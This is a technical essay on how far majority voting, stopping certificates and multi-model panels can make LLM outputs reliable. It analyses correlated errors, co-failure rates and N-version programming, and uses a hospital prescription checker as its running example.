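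A few harder steps can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose q drops from 0.998 to 0.9 on 100 of the million steps. The average error rate rises by only 0.001 percentage points, but at k = 3 the chance of a failed run rises from 0.8% to about 13.5%. A larger k would bring that chance back down, because the right answer is still the most likely answer on every step.

Increasing k doesn't help on steps where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If 1 step in 100,000 is like this, the puzzle has about ten of them. With q = 0.4 on those steps, voting with k = 3 gets each one wrong 77% of the time, for about eight errors in total, and voting with k = 10 gets each one wrong 98% of the time, for about ten. If q is close to zero on those steps, the expected number of errors is about ten whatever k is, and the chance of a run without errors is about 1 in 36,000.

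A pilot test is unlikely to find steps this rare. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tried 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step failed both times. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with up to 3 in 10,000 steps failing twice, or about 314 in the whole puzzle. They acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task, and suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that the votes don't all depend on one bad phrasing. That could help if the phrasing causes the errors. In Liu's test with Phi, varying the wording did leave more errors that voting could correct, but voting over the varied wordings was still less accurate than asking the plain question once.

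### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim a much more general result in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits business tasks, such as checking invoices, into small actions. For each action, it samples several responses from a mix of inexpensive models, groups them by meaning and picks one from the largest group. Starting from a 5% error rate per response, they report 0.11% with five samples and 3.4 errors per million with up to 13, which is the target of the Six Sigma method of manufacturing quality control.

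These error rates were calculated, not measured, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. According to an appendix, the rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". Demonstrating a rate of 3.4 per million by measurement would take about 881,000 graded actions without a failure. The calculation also doesn't match the system, because the formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 samples, not 3.4, and the system takes more than five samples only when the first five are split. Even with independent errors, at least four of the first five responses are wrong in 30 cases per million. If those wrong responses agree, which is the worst case the binomial formula assumes, the system accepts their answer without sampling further.

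The paper's own analysis of correlated errors gives a much higher figure. It models correlation by supposing that all the samples share one fate with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. The error rate after voting is then

(1 − ρ) · (error rate under independence) + ρp,

where p is the error rate of one response. The second term doesn't depend on the number of samples. Patel and colleagues report ρ of about 0.08 across model families, so with p = 5% the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. That is nearly 1,200 times the claimed rate. With varied temperatures they report ρ = 0.18, which gives 9,000 per million. (How often different models really fail together is the subject of a later section.)

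They nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake, because their expression for the largest tolerable ρ is the one for 1 − ρ. Solved correctly, their equation requires ρ to be below about 0.00007, even with unlimited samples. They do list as a limitation of the system that voting can't correct errors all the models share.

The 4,000 per million isn't a safe upper limit either, because it depends on the all-or-nothing model of correlation. Liu's formulas don't rely on that model of how q varies between questions. For repeated calls with a 5% error rate and ρ = 0.08, they put the error rate after endless voting between zero and 1.8%, or about 18,000 per million.

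## What does agreement among samples certify?

The MAKER system stopped voting on a step once one answer was three votes ahead. That rule has a known error rate only if q is known. If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, one side will still get three votes ahead, after nine votes on average. An *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, allows a program to stop early without knowing q, because the program may check it after every sample without raising the false-alarm probability.

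### Betting on an answer

An e-process works like a bet on an answer chosen in advance, for example from a few pilot calls. The stake starts at 1. Each new sample that agrees with the answer multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each one that disagrees multiplies it by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Sampling stops when the stake reaches 1/ε.

If the answer makes up a share p of the model's responses, the average multiplier is

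p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)(1 − λ) = 1 + λ(2p − 1).

This is at most 1 when p is one half or less. *Ville's inequality* (1939) states that if a stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. For example, suppose ε = 0.05 and a gambler quits on reaching 20. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, the gambler's average holding would exceed 1, which is impossible because the stake starts at 1 and never grows on average.

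With λ = 0.5, the stake reaches 17.1 after seven unanimous samples and 25.6 after eight, so eight are enough to pass 20. If one sample disagrees, ten agreeing samples are needed. With λ = 1, five unanimous samples are enough, but a single disagreement reduces the stake to zero. Smaller bets work better when the majority is narrow. At λ = 0.5, the stake tends to shrink unless the answer's share is above 63%. For a share of 60%, the best λ is 0.2, and reaching 20 takes about 150 samples. Since the share is unknown, programs usually divide the starting stake among several values of λ and add up the resulting stakes.

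A stake of 20 certifies that the answer makes up more than half of the responses this model would give to this prompt. The procedure certifies an answer without a majority at most 5% of the time, but a larger share of its certificates can be false. Suppose a hospital runs the procedure on 1,000 prompts, and the chosen answer has a majority on only 100 of them. On average, up to 45 of the other 900 could be certified by chance. Even if all 100 true majorities were certified too, 31% of the certificates could be false.

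The program also has to choose which answer to test before it draws the samples that count toward the certificate. If it bets on both "alert" and "no alert" and certifies whichever reaches 20 first, the limit on false certificates doubles to 10%.

### Unanimous and wrong

The bet never uses the correct answer, so a false answer can pass easily. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, drew 1,000 samples from Qwen3-30B for each problem in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one problem, all 1,000 samples gave the answer 243, but the correct answer was 393. The bet above would have certified 243 after eight samples. The most common answer was wrong on 6 of the 30 problems. (The prompt told the model to solve each problem in under 100 tokens, which probably caused some of these errors.)

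The model also had to choose an urgency level and where the patient should go in each of 72 emergency-room cases. In at least 19 of them, every sample gave the same answer, and that answer did not match the reference.

Wrong answers often win the vote with other models too. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, took nine samples per problem on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems. GPT-4.1 mini gave some wrong answer more often than the right one on 28.4% of the problems, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on 27.2%. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems, and it never appeared on more than a fifth of them.

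Certifying correctness requires labelled answers, and betting works there too. In a test of whether a checker's failure rate is below 0.1%, the largest bet multiplies the stake by 1/0.999 for each correct response and loses everything at the first failure. The stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 2,995 clean tests, the same number a fixed-size test needs. A bet half as large needs about 6,000 clean tests, but it doesn't lose everything at a failure, and each failure adds only about 1,400 tests. A hospital that chose this bet at the start could keep testing after a failure without lowering the confidence level.

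Li and Long use labelled data to give a guarantee that still holds after choosing among several set-ups. The ordinary 95% bound fails after such a choice because the set-up with the fewest errors was probably also lucky. When they picked the best of 25 set-ups for GPT-4.1 mini on GSM8K, the ordinary bound was too low in 22.5% of random splits of the data. In another test, they used 659 labelled problems to choose among four options for the number of votes. The chosen setting had an error rate of 3.9%, and their bound was 10.9%. A tighter method, also valid at any stopping time, gave 6.7%. For a setting and sample size fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 5.4%.

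### Favourites with less than half the responses

When answers are free text, one answer can be clearly the most common without having a majority. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 111 with probability 40% and three other numbers with probabilities 25%, 20% and 15%. A bet on a majority would rarely certify 111, however many samples the program took.

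*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduces the *Martingale Majority Certificate*, which runs two bets at once. One backs the leading answer against the runner-up, and the other backs it against all remaining answers combined. A sample that matches neither side of a bet leaves that bet's stake unchanged. The program stops when both stakes reach 1/ε. It needs no pilot calls, because before each new sample it bets on whichever answer leads so far.

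The leader must be the most common answer if it is more common than the runner-up and more common than all the remaining answers combined. In Komiyama and colleagues' example, the leader has 40%, the runner-up 25% and the rest 35%. The second margin is narrow, and certifying it at ε = 5% takes about 1,800 samples even with the best λ.

The proof covers cases in which the current leader fails one of the comparisons at every round. It doesn't directly cover a run in which the most common answer builds up the stakes and another answer then overtakes it. This gap may matter little in practice, because in Ota and colleagues' simulations the method certified an answer that was not the most common in at most 1.4% of runs, below the permitted 5%.

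CITE, the method that Ota and colleagues propose, certifies a preselected answer as the single most common one, even if the other answers together far outnumber it. It divides ε into three equal parts, one for each of these calculations:

- A bet compares the chosen answer with its closest observed rival. The stake has to reach 3/ε, which is 60 at ε = 5%.
- A second set of bets gives a lower bound on the chosen answer's share.
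- A third calculation gives an upper bound on the share of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. After t samples, this is the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3.

The program stops when the first stake is high enough and the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. It needs the upper bound because the most common answer may not have appeared yet. After nine samples, an unseen answer could still have a share of up to 42%, but after 100 the limit is 6.6%. With the best λ, comparing the answer that has a 40% share with the runner-up takes about 230 samples.

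Ota and colleagues simulated a similar case in which the leader had a 35% share, the runner-up had 20%, and 998 other answers shared the remaining 45%. CITE certified the leader in every run, using 259 samples on average and never more than 1,024. The Martingale Majority Certificate succeeded in 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples.

Stopping early saves samples but doesn't make the answers more accurate. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan allowed Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to 100 samples per problem on MATH-500. At ε = 10%, their rule used an average of 74.9, and accuracy was 62.2% with or without early stopping. Komiyama and colleagues use a Bayesian stopping rule without a bound on false certificates at a given threshold. With gpt-oss-20b, their rule used an average of three samples and was as accurate as always taking ten.

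Certificates also require fewer samples if a model is trained to agree with its own majority answers. In Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's analysis, this training multiplies the odds of the leading answer by a constant, whether that answer is right or wrong. A factor of six would raise a false leading answer's share from 40% to 80%, and the majority bet would certify it quickly. In their experiment, training with a related reward raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 62.2% to 85.6%. The analysis can't explain that gain, because multiplying the leading answer's odds never changes which answer leads.

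### One prompt or the average prompt

A hospital might want a claim about its checker in general, not about one prescription. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) shows that certificates for single prompts don't support such a claim. Suppose a model always gives its preselected answer on 30% of prompts and gives it 20% of the time on the rest. On average, it gives that answer 44% of the time, so a claim that it does so more than half the time would be false. Yet a program that draws one prompt and samples the model on it repeatedly will issue a certificate in at least 30% of runs.

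Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the claim about the average because earlier samples reveal which kind of prompt was drawn. The first bet is unfavourable on average, but after several samples agree, the prompt is probably one of the consistent ones, and the next bet is favourable. More samples of the same prompt only make its kind clearer. For estimating the average over prompts, they count as at most 1/ρ independent samples, where ρ is the correlation between the scores of samples from one prompt.

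Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured this with Claude Haiku 4.5, taking 30 samples per prompt at temperature 1. They used the first ten to select an answer, then scored each of the other 20 as +1 if it agreed with that answer and −1 if it didn't. The margin is the average score, so it is positive when more than half of the 20 samples agree with the answer.

| | GSM8K | AIME, 1983–2024 |
|---|---|---|
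| Prompts | 300 | 150 |
| Average margin | +0.96 | −0.15 |
| Prompts with a positive margin | 99% | 33% |
| ρ | 0.435 | 0.480 |
| Limit on effective samples per prompt | 2.3 | 2.1 |

On GSM8K the distinction hardly matters, because the model is consistent on nearly every prompt. On AIME, 24% of the prompts crossed a threshold set for ε = 5%, although the average margin was negative. This 24% is not an error rate, because all the certificates came from the 49 prompts, out of 150, that had a positive margin, and they may well have been right about those prompts. But none of them is evidence that the model is consistent on AIME problems in general.

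Some of the disagreement on AIME may come from the set-up. Responses had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and if one gave no explicit answer, the program took the last whole number in the text. A solution that was cut off at the limit could therefore count as a vote for an arbitrary number.

To certify the average, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe treat each prompt as one unit. The program averages each prompt's scores to get a number U between −1 and 1, then multiplies the stake by 1 + λU. If the prompts are independent draws and the average margin is zero or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies again. On AIME, this version issued no certificates in any random resample of the 150 prompts.

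If samples are the only cost, scoring one sample per prompt gives the most precise estimate for the money. If each new prompt also has a fixed cost equal to c samples, the best number of scored samples per prompt is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). For example, if each prompt needs ten pilot calls and ρ is 0.48, as on AIME, the best number is three. Scoring 20 samples per prompt would cost about 1.8 times as much for the same precision.

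### Shared openings and feedback between calls

Fresh calls with a fixed prompt meet the independence assumption here, as they do in voting, unless the provider changes the model or returns cached text. The certificate then applies to the settings the program used. At temperature 0, nearly any answer would pass, because the model gives almost the same output on every call.

Some systems save computation by generating the start of a response once and sampling several continuations. Suppose a checker misreads the dose in its opening lines 30% of the time and always reaches the wrong verdict when it does. Eight fresh calls would all be wrong about once in 15,000 attempts, but eight continuations of one opening would all be wrong 30% of the time. The certificate would still be valid for the narrower claim that more than half of the continuations of this opening reach that verdict. Agbeyegbe and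 Agbeyegbe did not measure how strongly real responses are correlated when they share an opening.

Feedback between calls is harder to handle. If each call reads the previous answers and copies them, eight agreeing responses provide no more evidence than the first. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's proof requires samples to be independent once the prompt and any shared opening are fixed, and they leave other kinds of dependence as an open problem. An engineer can avoid this dependence by running the whole exchange several times from the beginning and counting only the final answer of each run. If eight exchanges agree, their agreement certifies that more than half of such exchanges would end with that answer.

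## How often do different models fail together?

Eight agreeing samples from one model show only that the model is consistent. An engineer could also ask a different model the same question. If one model misidentifies Monomil XL and the other recognises it as a heart drug, comparing their answers exposes the error, but the comparison can't help if both models make the same mistake.

### The same wrong answer from two models

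*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face, averaged across pairs of models. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face.

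Models from the same company agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. In a regression, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a company, and 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate. Some of the agreement has no known explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated link between the two.

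Some wrong options may be tempting enough to mislead models that have little in common. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't detect a shared error by comparing answers. Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct.

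*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar result for a task with no examiner-written answer options. Three models diagnosed what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

### Panels and their best member

Kohli's panel of nine judges, equivalent to 2.18 effective votes, was barely more accurate than its best judge. The panel scored 72.0%, while a simulated panel of judges with the same error rates voting independently scored about 94%. The simulation used separate error rates for questions with low, medium and high human disagreement, so it accounted for some questions being harder for every judge. All nine real judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those,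 whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

The "right" answer in this test is the most common label among 100 people, so some of the judges' shared errors are probably defensible readings that most people did not choose. Kohli drew the questions in equal thirds from three levels of human disagreement, and at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of them. But even on those 179 questions, the panel was worth only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli found 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

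Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but four of the models scored higher on their own, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

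| Task | Panel | Best member | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, MNLI (9 judges) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Language inference, SNLI (9 judges) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likeliest explanation, AlphaNLI (9 judges) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better response, RewardBench (9 judges) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law (15 models) | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |

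The first four rows come from Kohli. The 98% for Colombian law follows from the 15 models' accuracies, which range from 57.7% to 90.5%. A vote among the same models would have easily beaten the best one if their errors were independent, so weak members don't explain the vote's poor result.

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about share prices. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if the errors had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that a single model would be right about 60% of the time, so the majority vote did about as well as one model.

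Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 made little difference to Kohli's panel, which remained worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either, as the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different companies.

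Beating the best member is a hard test because the experimenters identify that member after grading the answers. A hospital without labelled prescriptions doesn't know which model is best, and a vote at least protects it from choosing a bad one. In the Colombian test, the vote was about 10 percentage points better than the average model. With a few hundred labelled cases, though, the hospital could usually find a single model that does at least as well as the panel. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tried every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), 4.68% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (questions that require combining several documents).

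### When every model is wrong

A vote can fail even though some member had the right answer. In the Colombian test, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On the other 1.6%, no way of choosing among the 15 answers could have worked. The *co-failure rate* c is the share of inputs on which every member of a group fails. If a system always returns one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed

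1 − c,

because on those inputs every answer it could return is wrong. This limit applies to votes, to routers that send each question to one model, and to cascades that try a cheap model first. The most that any of them can gain over the best member is that member's error rate minus c.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured c for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, so c was 5.2%. The best model was wrong on 16.4%, and nearly a third of its errors were on problems that every other model also got wrong. A perfect selector would have beaten the best model by 11.2 percentage points. The Clopper–Pearson interval for c is 3.0% to 8.1%, so even at the lower end no selector could be right on more than 97.0% of such problems.

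| Task | All models wrong | c | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Its hardest level | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% | below 3% |

The intervals are wide and the groups differ in size. Only 18 models attempted the programming problems, and since an extra member can only lower c, all 67 might have done better. The science comparison is more informative, because the 79 free-response questions also appeared in multiple-choice form, where no question defeated every model. With four options, a model that knows nothing still guesses right a quarter of the time, and the chance that 52 independent guessers all miss is about 1 in 3 million. A multiple-choice test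 can therefore make a group look much safer than it will be when it writes its own answers. (Guessing doesn't help when one wrong option attracts everybody. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 5.1% of questions with only three options.)

Some co-failures are caused by faults in the test. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that answered correctly is marked as failing. Of the five Colombian questions that all 15 models missed, one depended on a document the models weren't given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, which the models tended not to choose. A hospital should have someone read the inputs on which all its checkers fail, because there will be few of them and they may reveal an ambiguous guideline.

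The limit of 1 − c is also hard to reach. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained a router to predict which of 15 models would be right. It scored 90.6% on questions not used in training, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. When GPT-5 mini was given a summary of the models' strengths and asked to choose one for each question, it always chose the best overall model, so it scored no higher than that model alone.

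For some designs, c is the system's failure rate. Suppose a pharmacist reviews a prescription whenever any of several checkers raises an alert. The system then misses a faulty prescription only if every checker misses it, so its miss rate is c, measured over faulty prescriptions. However, each checker also adds false alerts.

### Why pairwise correlations don't determine c

Error correlations between pairs of models take less data to estimate than c, but for three or more models, c cannot be calculated from them without a further assumption. Suppose components A and B each fail half the time, independently of each other. The table gives three rules for when a third component, C, fails.

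| C fails | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, regardless of A and B | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| When exactly one of A and B fails | 0 | 3/4 |
| When A and B both fail or both work | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under every rule, C fails half the time and its failures are independent of A's and of B's. For example, under the second rule, A and C fail together only when A fails and B works, which has probability 1/4, as independence requires. The three failure rates and the three pairwise correlations are the same under all three rules, yet c ranges from 0 to 1/4.

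The last column shows that a majority vote does worst under the rule that never lets all three fail. Donghwan Kim uses a piece of counting that explains why. If D is the average rate at which two given members fail together, a three-way vote is wrong at a rate of

3D − 2c.

The sum of the joint failures for the three pairs counts an input three times if all three models fail on it, so two must be subtracted for each such input to get the number of inputs on which a majority vote is wrong. If the pairwise sum stays the same, the vote is therefore wrong less often when all three models fail together more often. But a system in which any member can raise an alert misses a problem only when all three fail, so the best group of three for a vote may be the wrong group for that system.

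Even when failure rates are low, pairwise independence doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three checkers each miss 5% of faulty prescriptions, and every pair misses independently. If the three were fully independent, all of them would miss 0.0125% of the faulty prescriptions. With only pairwise independence, each pair misses 0.25% together, so all three could miss anything up to 0.25%, which is 20 times as much.

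To extend pairwise correlations to larger groups, analysts often assume a *Gaussian copula*. Each member has a hidden score on each question and fails when that score is below a threshold. The scores follow a bell curve and are correlated across members. Chen fitted the copula to MATH-500 using an average hidden correlation of 0.78, and it predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction to 2.3%, but the measured rate was 5.2%. The gap between the predicted and measured rates grew with the size of the group, from nothing for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

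Chen's explanation is that a share π of questions defeats every model for a common reason, while on the rest each fails independently at some rate a. For m models,

c = π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

With π = 5% and a = 10%, two models both fail on about 6% of questions, and no number of further models brings c below 5%. Under the Gaussian model, c falls towards zero as models are added. (The hidden correlation has to be estimated as such. Plugging in the ordinary correlation between 0/1 scores, 0.53, gives a prediction of 0.16% and makes the gap look like a factor of 32, an error that Chen made in an earlier version and corrected.)

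### Choosing models that differ

Combining different models can still help when their accuracy is similar. Chen compared three samples from the best single model with one sample from each of three different models, all of which scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.80 for the repeated samples and 0.42 for the different models, and the mixed group was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. When models were not matched for accuracy, a vote among three scored an average of 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro, across all 455 possible groups from a pool of 15 models.

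It is hard to measure diversity without rewarding bad models. Donghwan Kim examined one measure, the share of questions on which two models are not both right. It had a rank correlation of at least 0.967 with the models' average error rate on all three question sets, so choosing the most "diverse" group by this measure mostly means choosing the least accurate one.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compare models without using test answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. A compressor shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so responses with similar structure compress well together. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they repeated the measurement on scrambled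 versions of the same text.

They then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five by this measure and tested the top 200 on ten benchmarks. A group answered only if at least three members agreed. Per 100 questions, the selected groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 right ones, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 right for groups of similar accuracy. The selected groups left about 16 questions per 100 unanswered. All five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100 than in the comparison groups. The improvements are real but small, and they came from tests with fixed answers, so they may not carry over to free text or to agents. Under a stricter rule requiring four matching answers, the selected groups answered fewer questions than the comparison groups and were no more accurate on those they answered.

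An engineer who has a labelled sample from the task itself can choose members more directly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) describes a method that starts with one model and repeatedly adds the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answers. If errors were independent, the method would pick the most accurate models. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, where errors were correlated, it did better than choosing by accuracy.

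They also calculate what remains after adding endless models. If each has accuracy A and every pair has hidden correlation r, the error rate under the best possible way of combining them approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − A)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For 90% accurate models with r = 0.5, this is 3.5%. The formula assumes a Gaussian copula, and Chen's results suggest that this assumption is too optimistic about failures that all the models share.

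### Weighting votes that depend on each other

Instead of changing the members, an engineer can change how the votes count. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the votes on a yes-or-no question with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. If vⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a pattern of votes, given the truth, is proportional to

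exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs. Each hⱼ describes one judge's tendency to vote yes, and each Wⱼₖ describes how strongly two judges tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on whether the true answer is yes or no.

If only the hⱼ depend on the truth, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for overlap between judges. If the Wⱼₖ also depend on the truth, then whether two particular judges agree is itself evidence about the truth. Suppose judges 2 and 3 usually agree when the truth is no and usually disagree when it is yes. If judge 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the majority vote is yes, but the agreement between judges 2 and 3 is evidence for no.

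The paper proves that ignoring this can reduce accuracy substantially, however many judges there are. In its most extreme example, every judge votes yes half the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. When the true answer is no, the votes split about evenly. When it is yes, most judges vote the same way, but they are equally likely to agree on yes or on no. A rule that assumes independence gets no useful information from these votes, while a rule that uses only the size of the majority becomes almost perfect as judges are added. This second rule can answer yes even when every judge has voted no, so the limit of 1 − c doesn't apply to it.

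Balasubramanian and colleagues' conference poster reports large gains over a weighted vote that assumes independence. With ten judges, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 91.2% for search relevance, from 69.4% to 79.2% for toxicity and from 73.7% to 80.1% for summary quality. Kohli had much less success. Weighting judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Those methods do not model the dependence between judges. A method that does closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

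Ten judges form 45 pairs, so if the couplings can depend on the true answer, there are 90 to estimate. The method learns them from unlabelled votes by guessing the true answers, fitting the couplings and repeating, and the result depends on the model having the right form. The model includes only pairwise couplings, so if it were fitted to components A, B and C, it would predict a co-failure rate of 1/8 under all three rules. The method may well improve a checker's accuracy, but it can't provide an upper bound on c.

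### Errors that two models both accept

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ask what an engineer gains by pairing models from different families. They had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. The formula for two calls with the same failure rate extends to models that accept false claims at different rates, p₁ and p₂. Both accept a false claim with probability

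p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A simple classifier called a *probe* extracted each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. Correlation accounts for only about half of the rate of joint false acceptance, and a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

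The same trade-off applies to medication checkers. If two checkers each miss 5% of faulty orders and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, they both miss the same order in 1.7% of cases. Replacing one with a checker from another model family that lowers ρ to 0.2 but misses 10% of faulty orders raises that share to 1.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. One of the two must be false, so if two models each accept both, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions were enough to show that at least 2% to 11%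 were false. Half of the claims were false by design, so these percentages would be lower where false claims are rarer.

Checking for contradictions can't detect the error when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts look the same as those of two models that are right. A classifier trained on labelled examples can find some of these errors. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar data but only 64% to 66% on new datasets, compared with 50% by chance. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, no amount of data can rule out that both models are wrong every time they agree.

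## Do independently generated programs fail independently?

A hospital can ask a model once to write a program that adds up a prescription's daily dose and compares it with the maximum, then run that program on every prescription without further model calls. *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, adds redundancy. Several programmers write the program from one specification without consulting each other, and the system runs all their versions on every input and returns the majority's output. With only two versions, the system can stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs gave different results.

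A finished program normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so running one program three times and voting achieves nothing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that its failures are still a matter of chance because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. Each program has a fixed set of inputs on which it fails, and its failure rate is the probability that the next input is in that set. Running several different programs helps to the extent that these sets don't overlap.

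### Why some inputs defeat many programs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why some overlap is likely even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the *difficulty* of input x, the share of all the programs that such programmers might write that fail on x. If an engineer draws two of these programs independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

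P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, and so the average failure rate of a single program. The two programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

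The extra term matters far more when failures are rare. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. A single program fails about 200 times per million inputs. Two programs fail together about 6 times per million, compared with 0.04 if their failures were independent. A majority vote needs 17 programs to fail less than once per billion inputs, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

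This is the same variance that limits voting over repeated calls, with programs in place of responses. It equals ρ·p(1 − p) in the notation used there. The result is an average over all the pairs of programs an engineer might draw, so two particular programs may have no failures in common.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs from two different development methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty for every input, so

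P(both fail) = E[θ_A·θ_B] = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

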